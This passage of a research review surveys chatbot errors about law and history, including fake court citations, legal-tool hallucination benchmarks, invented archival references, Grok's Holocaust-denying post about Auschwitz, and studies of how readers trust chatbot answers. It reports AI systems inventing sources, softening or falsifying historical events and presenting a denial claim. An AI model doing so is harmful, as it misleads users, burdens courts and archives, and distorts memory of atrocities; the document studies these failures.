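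The city claimed an accuracy of over 95%. The auditors recalculated this from the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025, before counting answers that the city had labelled as having "room for improvement". These figures still relied on the city's own grading, and its August report recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors easily found some.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said that ending it would save about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was sending visitors to its ordinary website. Mamdani's administration still uses AI, and City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes pressure on him both to expand its use and to restrict it.

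### Court cases that do not exist

A citation to an American court case usually consists of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series and a page number. A language model can invent one as easily as it can invent a vote count for an old statute. In the best-known example, lawyers suing the airline Avianca over a passenger's injury used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the court asked about the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more invented citations. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

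Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025 to find out whether AI hallucinations were really a problem for courts. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases around the world (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

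The database includes cases in which a court has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin also makes a few exceptions for alleged but unconfirmed AI use. The database omits any case in which the judge failed to notice an invented ruling. It also omits people who never go to court, such as a tenant who reads about a fictitious ruling and gives up a good claim, so it provides little evidence of how often chatbots mislead them.

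Charlotin thinks the number is small, "all things considered", and it seems to be falling. He counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools. But part of the fall is probably due to delays in finding decisions. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May and grew by 879 over the next six months, while the quarterly figures include only about 700 decisions from that period. The rest must be older decisions that he found late, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise as he finds more.

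National counts are smaller and follow different rules. National Magazine (2026) reports 138 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of them. Of the 138 decisions, 7 came in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026, and the magazine concludes that the problem is getting worse. Its count stops before most of the decline in Charlotin's figures. In Britain, a barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

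State prosecutors have also cited invented cases. England's Crown Prosecution Service admitted in July 2026 that it had put AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. Three months later, another of its records was found to rely on a 2024 ruling, *R v J*, that does not exist. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor said she had meant a different case, from 2009. The judges called this explanation unsatisfactory but decided the mistake did not affect the outcome, because the legal principles in the record were sound or uncontroversial enough to stand without the citation. The court did not explain where the citation came from, so AI may or may not have produced it.

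### Real sources with wrong answers

Legal research companies have added chatbots that retrieve text from their databases of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the LexisNexis tool and two from its rival Thomson Reuters on 202 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim that the source did not support.

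The retrieval-based tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated on 17–33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Magesh and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues, which found rates of 58–82% for general-purpose models. The two studies asked different questions, so the difference between their rates does not measure how much retrieval helped.

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often but refused or answered incompletely more than 60% of the time. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, about one in five from Lexis+ AI was a hallucination, compared with more than two in five from Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters's other tool, on its Westlaw service, hallucinated most often, on 33% of questions.

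These errors differ in how a reader could find them. The examples below are from Magesh and colleagues. The checks in the last column draw on advice from Hicks of the Free Law Project, which runs a free search service for American court records.

| What is wrong | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The text does not exist | Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules | Looking up the rule or citation |
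| The text is no longer law | Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022 | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did to a ruling |
| The source does not support the claim | Lexis+ AI credited a real ruling to Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge | Reading the ruling |

A hasty check would have missed the error in the *Casey* example. The tool linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which is real and has not been overturned. That case describes the old standard, and the citator gave it a favourable mark. A reader would have noticed the problem only by opening the case and recognizing *Casey* in the discussion, or by already knowing about the 2022 ruling. LexisNexis could still call the link hallucination-free in the narrow sense that it led to a genuine document.

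Retrieval is also harder for legal questions. A search system looks for text that resembles the question, but a close match can come from the wrong state or decade. A special rule may also override a general one that appears far more often in the model's training text. The model may then follow the general rule even when the exception is in the text it was given.

The 17–33% range comes from tests run in spring 2024, and LexisNexis replaced its tool soon afterwards. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives the range as the rate for legal research tools, citing the version of the study that a law journal published in 2025. The test questions were also harder than average. More than a third concerned recent changes or differences between courts, and about a tenth had false premises, such as the idea that a pedestrian commits theft by blocking sunlight from someone's solar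 panels. Newer research suggests that the subtler errors persist. Hicks describes a 2026 test by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on rulings that courts had set aside.

### Wrong text and contested readings

Few researchers have tested chatbots on the questions that ordinary people ask about constitutions. Magesh and colleagues included constitutional cases, but their questions were for lawyers. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few recent tests outside the United States. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, they gave 20 models 203 questions about China's constitution and 2,100 other questions. Of the constitutional questions, 90 were factual, 90 tested understanding of provisions and 23 described situations.

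The test graded answers on whether they complied with China's content rules, and a refusal could count as compliant. It also put factual errors and unacceptable opinions in the same category. A model can therefore score high without knowing what the constitution says, by declining to answer or by giving the official reading of a disputed point.

In a further experiment, Cui and colleagues gave ten models the full text of the constitution and told them to base their answers on it. Another model judged whether the answers applied the relevant principles. GPT-5.1 applied them in every answer, Llama 3.1 70B in 39% and a small DeepSeek model in 30%.

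Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, found a similar problem when they examined the mistakes of three Korean models on 7,340 Korean questions, many from professional licensing exams. On questions that needed only a remembered fact or rule, about 70% of the errors came from missing or mistaken knowledge. When the models had to choose between competing rules, they answered only 60% of questions correctly, and many errors came from misapplying a rule they knew. They still made such errors when the researchers supplied the necessary knowledge. Constitutional questions, which were not the study's focus, often require the same kind of choice, between a principle and its exception.

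A reader can catch many false statements about a constitution by checking its text. A chatbot might date the US Constitution's Twenty-seventh Amendment to 1789, when Congress proposed it, although the states did not ratify it until 1992. It might say that the president has the power to declare war, which Article I gives to Congress, or quote a clause about "separation of church and state", a phrase that does not appear in the document. A reader who checks the text can still be misled, because printed copies include repealed provisions such as the Eighteenth Amendment's ban on alcohol, which the Twenty-first repealed in 1933.

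Looking up the text helps much less when people disagree about what it means. The Constitution lets the president grant pardons for federal offences "except in Cases of Impeachment" but does not mention whether presidents can pardon themselves, and legal scholars disagree about it. A chatbot that replies flatly that they can, or that they cannot, may quote the text accurately but still gives the false impression that the question is settled. On many ordinary legal questions, federal appeals courts in different regions have reached opposite conclusions, so the right answer depends on where the reader lives.

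An audit that allows one correct answer per question will miss or even reward a reply that presents a disputed legal question as settled. CitizenQuery-UK treats gov.uk as the only authority, which works well for a passport fee. But official guidance also contains the government's interpretation of the law, which a court can reject. For a disputed question, the reference answer should state who disagrees and which courts, if any, have ruled. A good reply would include this and say whether any ruling binds the courts where the reader lives.

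Chatbots can also err by presenting a settled question as open. American tax protesters have long argued that the states never properly ratified the Sixteenth Amendment, which allows the federal income tax, but courts have repeatedly rejected the argument. An answer that gave both sides equal weight might sound fair, but a reader who stopped paying tax because of it would lose in court.

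## Errors about history and invented archival records

Questions about the past have no official source of correct answers like the one gov.uk provides for passport fees, so a reader who doubts a chatbot's account of a famine or a coup has to compare it with books and archives, and historians may disagree. Some governments also promote false accounts of what they or their predecessors did, and language models learn from those accounts along with the accurate ones.

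Chatbots make at least four kinds of error about history:

- They get a detail of a real event wrong. Makhortykh (2024), in *AI and the Holocaust*, a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, notes that chatbots may give distorted figures when asked how many people died in a particular massacre.
- They invent an event. ChatGPT described campaigns of "Holocaust by drowning" that never took place, according to the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance in IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*.
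- They describe a real event but soften its worst facts or leave them out, for example by calling a genocide a displacement of population.
- They cite a source that does not exist, such as a letter with a made-up catalogue number.

A reader can check a date in any good reference book. An account that plays down what happened is harder to catch, because every sentence in it may be true. A reader who searches for an invented letter will not find it, but that does not prove the letter never existed.

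### Softened accounts of real events

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, built a test called HistoricalMisinfo from 500 contested events in 45 countries and regions. They wrote two short accounts of each event, one based on mainstream scholarship and one based on a false version that a government or political movement has promoted. For the 1979 war between China and Vietnam, the factual account describes a large Chinese ground offensive across the border, and the false one describes a successful "self-defensive counterattack".

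A language model then wrote eleven kinds of request about each event, including a direct question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a fact check. The researchers sent these 5,500 neutral requests to five mid-sized models. They also made a second set that pushed for the false version, for example by asking for a text that defended a country against "false accusations". Three other language models compared every answer with both accounts, and a majority vote determined whether the answer was closer to the factual one.

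| Model | Answers that did not match the factual account, neutral request | Same, when the request pushed for the false version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The graders scored each answer that failed this comparison from 1 to 4, where 1 meant that the answer presented the false version as the truth. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of the failed answers received a 1. Even for Mistral-7B, the weakest model, such answers made up about 1.3% of all answers to neutral requests.

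Failed answers more often softened the event or treated the two versions as equally credible. Softening accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, and false balance for 44.7% of Grok-3-mini's. In an example from Ortu and colleagues, a softened answer might describe a state-organized famine as "agricultural difficulties." Readers who know nothing about the famine would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

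The failure rates also include some fairly good answers. About a quarter of Qwen3-32B's failures scored 4, meaning they stated the core facts but hedged or contained small errors. If these answers didn't count as failures, the model's failure rate on neutral requests would fall from 13.9% to about 10.4%.

Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the highest failure rates, while fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters had the lowest. The requests may explain part of the difference. Social media posts were limited to 280 characters, which left little room to explain who did what to whom. The debate request asked for balanced arguments for and against a claim, but graders could fail an answer that gave both sides without saying which was right.

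When researchers requested a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, the model invented one. It wrote that a dam had burst on the Nyadverka River on 24 August 1957, sweeping away villages and killing hundreds of people. The researchers meant the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Urals and contaminated villages, and which Soviet officials hid. A request that named Kyshtym might have produced an accurate label, but the model could also have replied with a question about which accident they meant. Nothing in the label's wording would have warned a museum visitor that the event was invented. The test's four-point scale has no grade for invented events, so the results do not show how often the model produced them.

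The results for requests that pushed for the false version look much worse than those for election rumours, where chatbots refuted about nine in ten false claims in ISD's audit. But ISD asked loaded questions, while Ortu and colleagues asked for writing with a given slant. Someone who asks for a patriotic defence of an invasion usually knows what kind of text to expect, although a student who learned only the official version at school might ask in good faith. People who later read the speech or article without knowing what its author requested are more at risk. Ortu and colleagues did not measure whether such text changes readers' opinions.

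Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that no professional historian helped to choose the events or write the accounts. The entry on Guinea's Cultural Revolution, for instance, has 1960 in its title and 1968 in its text. Seven countries account for 84% of the events, and China alone for 20%. Guinea has a tenth of the events but about a fifth of the failures, because models failed on 38% of requests about it, compared with 11% for Germany. Iran had the highest failure rate, 53%, but that figure is based on only one event. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models do better on events such as the Holocaust because the training text covers them extensively and consistently, and worse on events with little documentation in English. That would fit the results for local government questions, where models also did worse and information was probably scarce.

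The AI graders are another weakness. One failed 8.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to neutral requests, while another failed 28.2% of the same answers. When five people graded a sample of 30 answers, the AI graders' majority verdict matched the people's about 86% of the time. Ortu and colleagues point out that this was better than the agreement among the people. But the 14% disagreement rate is larger than the failure rates of the two best models, so the true rates for those models could be much higher or lower. The researchers also tested no leading model, so the figures don't measure error rates for the chatbots that most people use now.

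### How much history newer models know

Leading models do very well on school history. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them the history exams from Poland's school-leaving exam for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 96.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.2%. Pupils averaged 44.1%, and every model scored at or above their 94th percentile. The exams and official answers are online, so some models may have seen them in training, but the models did worst on the kind of question that memorized answers should have made easy.

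Most of the models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by as much as 10.8 percentage points. Grok 4 scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. On some questions, the models identified the right people and ideas but put them in the wrong period, especially when the subject was communist Poland. In one question, the models had to pick the oldest of three quoted documents. They recognized the documents, but only three of the eight models picked the right one in every attempt.

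The essays suggest that a chatbot can earn high marks despite poor historical reasoning. When a topic called for an argument against a given thesis, GPT-5.4 failed to provide one in two-thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued for the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those on the right side. A reader who asks a chatbot to test a doubtful theory about the past may likewise get a polished defence of it.

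School exam results are also weak evidence of specialist knowledge. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues tested seven models in 2024 on a database covering 600 past societies, most of them from before the Industrial Revolution. Each question asked whether a society had a certain feature, such as writing, and the options were present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. "Inferred" means scholars have only indirect evidence.

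GPT-4 Turbo did best, with a balanced accuracy of 46%, where guessing would give 25%. It had scored 95.8% on a test of high-school world history. The answer options explain some of this gap, because a model that knew a society had writing would still get no credit if it chose "inferred present" when the evidence was direct. This marking is strict, but readers need the distinction, because an answer that presents an inference as an established fact misinforms them even if the inference is correct. The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

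All seven of those models are now old, so the 46% should not be taken as a description of current chatbots. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a page in a database of AI tests, still lists results for only seven models. More recent work suggests that specialist history remains difficult. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested research skills with material from the Chinese imperial examinations, and leading models did poorly.

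Comparing two chatbots' answers can also miss errors. In *HalluScore* (2026), a hallucination test that includes history questions, many models gave false answers to the same questions. Two DeepSeek models overlapped on 65.8% of their hallucinations. GPT-5 made fewer errors, and its overlap with most other models was often below 35%. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on 83% of the historical questions, a rate that probably reflects the questions' difficulty more than everyday use. If two chatbots disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, especially when the same company made them.

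### The Holocaust and Grok's post about Auschwitz

According to Makhortykh's report for UNESCO, which describes an earlier generation of chatbots, Google's Bard (renamed Gemini in 2024) occasionally invented eyewitness testimony when users asked about lesser-known incidents in the Holocaust. Models are most likely to guess on such subjects. Invented testimony also does harm that a wrong date does not, because it gives Holocaust deniers, who accuse survivors of making up their stories, an example to point to.

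The report covers four other dangers: faked video and audio, manipulation of chatbots by extremists, biased training data, and oversimplification. On oversimplification, IHRA reports that 60–80% of search engines' top image results for the Holocaust show a single site, Auschwitz-Birkenau. The report gives examples of false chatbot answers but not how often they occurred, so it cannot serve as a baseline for judging whether later models have improved.

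The best-known recent case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also posts replies on his social network X. In November 2025, someone asked Grok to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi, according to The JC (2025). Grok replied in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and not for mass killing. Holocaust deniers have long made the same claim. The Nazis murdered more than a million people at the camp, many of them with this gas. AFP's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reported that the post was still visible two days later and had a million views.

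The Associated Press reported that later posts from Grok's account called the reply wrong and cited evidence of the murders, but that X gave no explanation. When the AP asked Grok about Auschwitz that Friday, its answers appeared accurate. The camp did also use Zyklon B against lice, so a reader who checked only that part of the original claim would have found it confirmed.

Grok's models do well in tests of history. Grok-3-mini had the lowest failure rate on neutral requests in HistoricalMisinfo, and Grok 4 came third in the Polish exam. But a good average does not rule out a serious falsehood in a given conversation. This falsehood could have been influenced by the discussion Grok was replying to, the company's instructions to the model or the randomness in how the model chooses words. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these contributed unless the company explains.

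Denying the Nazi genocide is a crime in France. Several ministers reported Grok's posts to the Paris prosecutor, and two rights groups filed a criminal complaint. Prosecutors added the posts to an investigation of X that had begun in January 2025 with complaints about the platform's algorithm. Corbet (2026) reports in *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* that they raided X's Paris offices in February 2026 and asked Musk to attend a voluntary interview on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that he did not appear and investigating judges took over the case in May.

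Holocaust denial is a small part of that case. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the list of nine suspected offences. One is contesting crimes against humanity by means of Grok, and the other eight concern matters such as sexual images of children and the misuse of personal data. X denies any wrongdoing, and Musk called the raid a political attack. In late August, Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for judges to place Musk under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). If the case goes further, the courts may have to decide whether a company or its owner can be guilty of Holocaust denial when a chatbot generated the text.

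### Requests for records that never existed

Archives identify each file by a reference, usually a string of letters and numbers, so that researchers can request that exact file. A language model can invent a reference as easily as it can invent a court case. The invented reference is harder to check, because court cases are public records that anyone can look up, while an archival document may exist as a single copy in a box that nobody has described in detail.

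In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organization with large and heavily used archives, warned that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole online platforms. Its *Important notice* also claims that chatbots always produce an answer and "cannot indicate that no information exists". This claim is too strong, since some current models often decline to answer.

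In *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano gives two examples of sources that do not exist: the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. Both names sound like things the Red Cross might have. Vergano also spoke to Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia, which estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. That figure covers all questions that seem to come from ChatGPT, only some of which contain invented citations. It is also one library's estimate, and staff presumably have to judge from an email's wording whether a chatbot wrote it.

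Falls told Vergano that it is much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist than to prove the same of a published work. A librarian can check a supposed article against the journal's table of contents, but there may be no complete list of unpublished letters. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, said that even for articles she cannot definitively prove that one does not exist. She can only explain where it should be and report that it is not there. Before ChatGPT, she could be fairly sure that a citation referred to something real, even if it was hard to obtain (WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026)).

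When an archive can't find a record that a chatbot invented, the person asking for it may suspect the archive of hiding it. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that a Red Cross report from 1943 describes the camp where her grandfather died, and gives a file number. She writes to the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva, and an archivist replies that there is no such file. To her, it looks as if the institution is denying that it has a document about an atrocity, and the denial looks more suspicious when the invented reference is more exact. The ICRC evidently expects this reaction, since it assures readers in its notice that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information.

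An archive cannot tell people that every file it fails to find is imaginary, because real documents are sometimes unavailable too. The citation may be incomplete, or another institution may hold the document. The ICRC also warns visitors in its guide to digitization that it may have removed the files they want from public access.

When chatbots invent references, a document that archive staff can't find is less likely to exist. Suppose an archive receives 90 requests for real documents and its staff fail to find 9 of them. All 9 exist somewhere, so a researcher has good reason to keep pressing. If the archive also receives 10 requests for documents that a chatbot invented, the staff fail 19 times, and in more than half of those cases there is nothing to find. Neither the researcher nor the archivist knows which ones, so the archive has to spend time on all of them.

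The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose when one came from AI. Falls said the library would probably also limit the time its staff spend on verification. These measures are a reasonable response to many doubtful requests, but they disadvantage people with real but badly cited documents, whose requests take the longest. heise online's *AI* reports that librarians have also noticed a loss of trust. None of these institutions has published a count of invented references, so the evidence that the problem is growing comes from staff observations.

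Some archives now offer their own chatbots, which reduce the risk of invented references. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, describe such tools at the European Parliament's archives and the National Library of Luxembourg, and a pilot at the US National Archives. These chatbots retrieve digitized documents and list the ones they used, so readers can open the sources. But they can search only what the archive has chosen to digitize. Someone who asks what happened on 1 January 1944 may get an accurate summary of a few surviving newspapers and mistake it for a complete account of the day.

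Finn and Khosrowi object in particular to how institutions promote these tools. The European Parliament's archives told the public that its records "now speak directly to citizens". A historian would ask who wrote each record, what they wanted to hide and which records did not survive, and a short answer with references can make those questions seem unnecessary. The article advises archives to present these programs mainly as a way to find documents and to be careful about offering them as a source of answers. Its argument is conceptual and it does not measure how users interpret the answers, but the advice is sound whatever such a study would find.

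### From a chatbot's answer into the written record

A false answer normally disappears with the conversation. It lasts longer if someone copies it into an article, a family history or a footnote, where later readers cannot tell that a chatbot wrote it. If a search service then finds that text, another chatbot can cite it as a source. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others, though people who worry about this loop sometimes describe it as already well established.

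Chatbots invent sources, and people pass them on. Archives receive requests for records that chatbots made up, and invented cases have appeared in court filings written by professionals. False citations can also enter Wikipedia, though its editors can look up a made-up reference and remove it.

A model-written encyclopedia has less protection of this kind. Musk's company launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of it and found that much of the text derived heavily from Wikipedia, although the articles were much longer. The sources differed more than the text did, and Grokipedia cited many more sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted. It linked dozens of times to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and Infowars, a conspiracy site. Its articles on elected officials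 and controversial subjects resembled Wikipedia's less than its other articles did.

*Epistemic Substitution* (2025), in an analysis updated with data from September 2026, compared 200 Grokipedia articles on core topics with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. Scholarly works made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations in 88% of the pairs. Grokipedia also cited proportionally less news reporting and gave fewer citations per thousand words. These comparisons did not measure how many of Grokipedia's statements are false, and a poorly sourced statement or a paragraph taken from Wikipedia may still be accurate. They do show that Grokipedia gives readers, on average, less material for checking its claims than Wikipedia does.

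ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 model also cited Grokipedia nine times when the Guardian asked it more than a dozen questions in January 2026, according to *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, a reprint in Ammon News. Some of the questions were about Iran's political institutions, and others were about Sir Richard Evans, the historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving in Irving's libel suit. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* calls these topics specific but controversial. The Guardian's sample was small and its questions were not typical, so the result does not show how often an ordinary user would see Grokipedia cited.

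These cases show that a model-written encyclopedia exists, that its sourcing is weaker than Wikipedia's and that another company's chatbot has used it. None is a documented example of an invented fact passing from one chatbot's guess into an encyclopedia and then into another chatbot's cited answer. It is also conjecture that such errors are accumulating in training text fast enough to make later models worse at history. Models have become better at school history as the amount of AI-written text online has grown, which counts against the more alarming versions of this idea, though exam questions are about well-documented events.

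The risk is more plausible for obscure subjects, where an error can fill a data void (a topic with few or no search results) without anyone intending to deceive. No one will have written about a Red Cross file that a chatbot invented, so the first blog post to mention it becomes the only search result.

Warning labels help only while they stay attached to the text. LLMpedia's *International Committee of the Red Cross archives* is an encyclopedia entry that GPT-5-mini wrote without looking anything up. The entry is part of a research project, and a note at the top of the page warns that it may contain hallucinations. Someone who reads a sentence from the entry in a chatbot's answer may not see that warning.

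## How far readers trust chatbot answers and check them

People who tell a pollster that AI is unreliable may still believe a chatbot's answer about postal voting and act on it without opening a link. Surveys measure what people say they trust, experiments measure how credible they find a given text, and browsing records show whether they looked any further. These results often disagree, so a survey finding that people distrust AI is little help in estimating how many would follow a wrong instruction.

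### What people say in surveys

Americans have a poor opinion of AI in general. Most adults in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll thought AI was developing too fast. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and about six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly. Yet about half of the adults in that survey used chatbots.

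A person may dislike AI because of worries about jobs or privacy and still think ChatGPT gets its facts right. About three in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots help keep them informed, while 5% said chatbots make them less informed. Those three in ten are probably around 60% of chatbot users. In the Reuters Institute's six-country poll in mid-2025, about half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them.

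People also use chatbots partly because they are convenient. Pew Research Center (2026) found that people who get health information from chatbots are more likely to call it convenient than accurate. People who don't use chatbots often cite possible inaccuracy as a reason, but they more often cite lack of interest.

### The same text in different formats

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot's format makes a text more believable (*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*). In two experiments, 1,222 people read a page that looked like Wikipedia, watched a recording of ChatGPT typing the same words, or watched an Alexa speaker read them aloud. The texts answered general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Half of the texts each person saw were accurate and half contained errors.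 One faulty text advised anyone who meets a wolf to make loud noises to avoid being noticed.

On average, people found the accurate texts more credible than the faulty ones. Researchers call the size of this difference discernment. Discernment was lower with Alexa than with the encyclopedia page in both experiments. It was also clearly lower with ChatGPT in the second experiment, but the difference in the first was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that typed chat makes errors harder to spot is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Removing the brand names made no difference, so ChatGPT's reputation does not seem to be the cause.

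Participants in a study by Anderl and colleagues said they generally trusted encyclopedias more than ChatGPT or Alexa. But they rated the texts they read as more credible when those texts came from ChatGPT or Alexa. People can therefore find an answer more credible when it comes from a source they say they trust less.

A newer experiment found a clearer effect. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts. One false text claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four texts in a single format and rated each from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible).

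| Format | Average rating of true texts | Average rating of false texts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format barely changed how credible readers found the true texts, but the ChatGPT format made the false ones more credible, which halved discernment. Readers still leaned towards disbelieving the false texts, rating them below the midpoint of 3. Discernment was even lower with the forum format, which suggests that a conversational layout matters more than the AI label. The study can't confirm this, however, because the forum page showed a username that hinted at medical expertise and the article had a photograph. It also used only two false texts.

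Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found that 606 participants rated texts as equally credible in a ChatGPT layout, a Wikipedia layout and plain type, though they found AI-written text clearer than human writing. The texts contained no major errors, so this result fits the Polish one, in which format mattered only for false texts. Anderl and colleagues suggest instead that format had no effect because the ChatGPT layout in the 2023 study felt less like a conversation than their own recordings of ChatGPT typing.

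### Whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

A model's internal probabilities carry some information about whether an answer is right, but readers see only the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information readers miss. In the study, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some questions came from a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and others were trivia with short answers, on subjects that included history and politics. Three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, supplied the answers.

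The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models themselves gave their answers. They first sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% confident in 40 others, of which 20 are right. The reader's confidence is 30 percentage points too high for the first group and matches the accuracy of the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18. In all three tests, readers had a much larger calibration error than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

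This overconfidence may come partly from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50–63% right. People who were used to a more reliable chatbot would have overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers would probably overestimate a current model's accuracy by less on everyday questions.

The second measure avoids this problem because it ignores a reader's overall level of confidence. It is the percentage of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one received the higher confidence. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones scores 50%. Readers scored 59–60%, and the models' own probabilities scored 75–78%. The explanations therefore helped readers only slightly in spotting wrong answers and did not convey the much better information in the models'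 probabilities.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging whether answers were right. In a second round, Steyvers and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's long explanations, with a median of 115 words, with short ones of 34 words and a third version that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", about nine words in all. Confidence rose with each increase in length, but readers scored 54% on the pairs measure with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance. A reader who asks a chatbot to explain a doubtful answer may therefore become more convinced of it without being any better able to tell whether it is right.

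When participants disagreed with the model, they were right slightly less often than it was. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Rejecting a right answer, as participants did in that 39% of cases, is underreliance, while accepting a wrong one is overreliance. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and the instructions told them to use their own knowledge along with the model's response.

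### What links and marks of doubt do to trust

In January 2024, Google's AI gave a partly false answer about how governments fight inflation. It recommended higher government spending and tax cuts, which fight deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) used this answer and eight others in an experiment with 4,927 US adults that spring. People who saw the inflation answer with its links trusted it more than people who saw the same words without them.

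Five of the nine questions came from policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four concerned inflation, vaccines, climate change and jobs that AI might replace. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into one trust score. One group saw plain AI answers, and five other groups saw the same words with something added or a different label.

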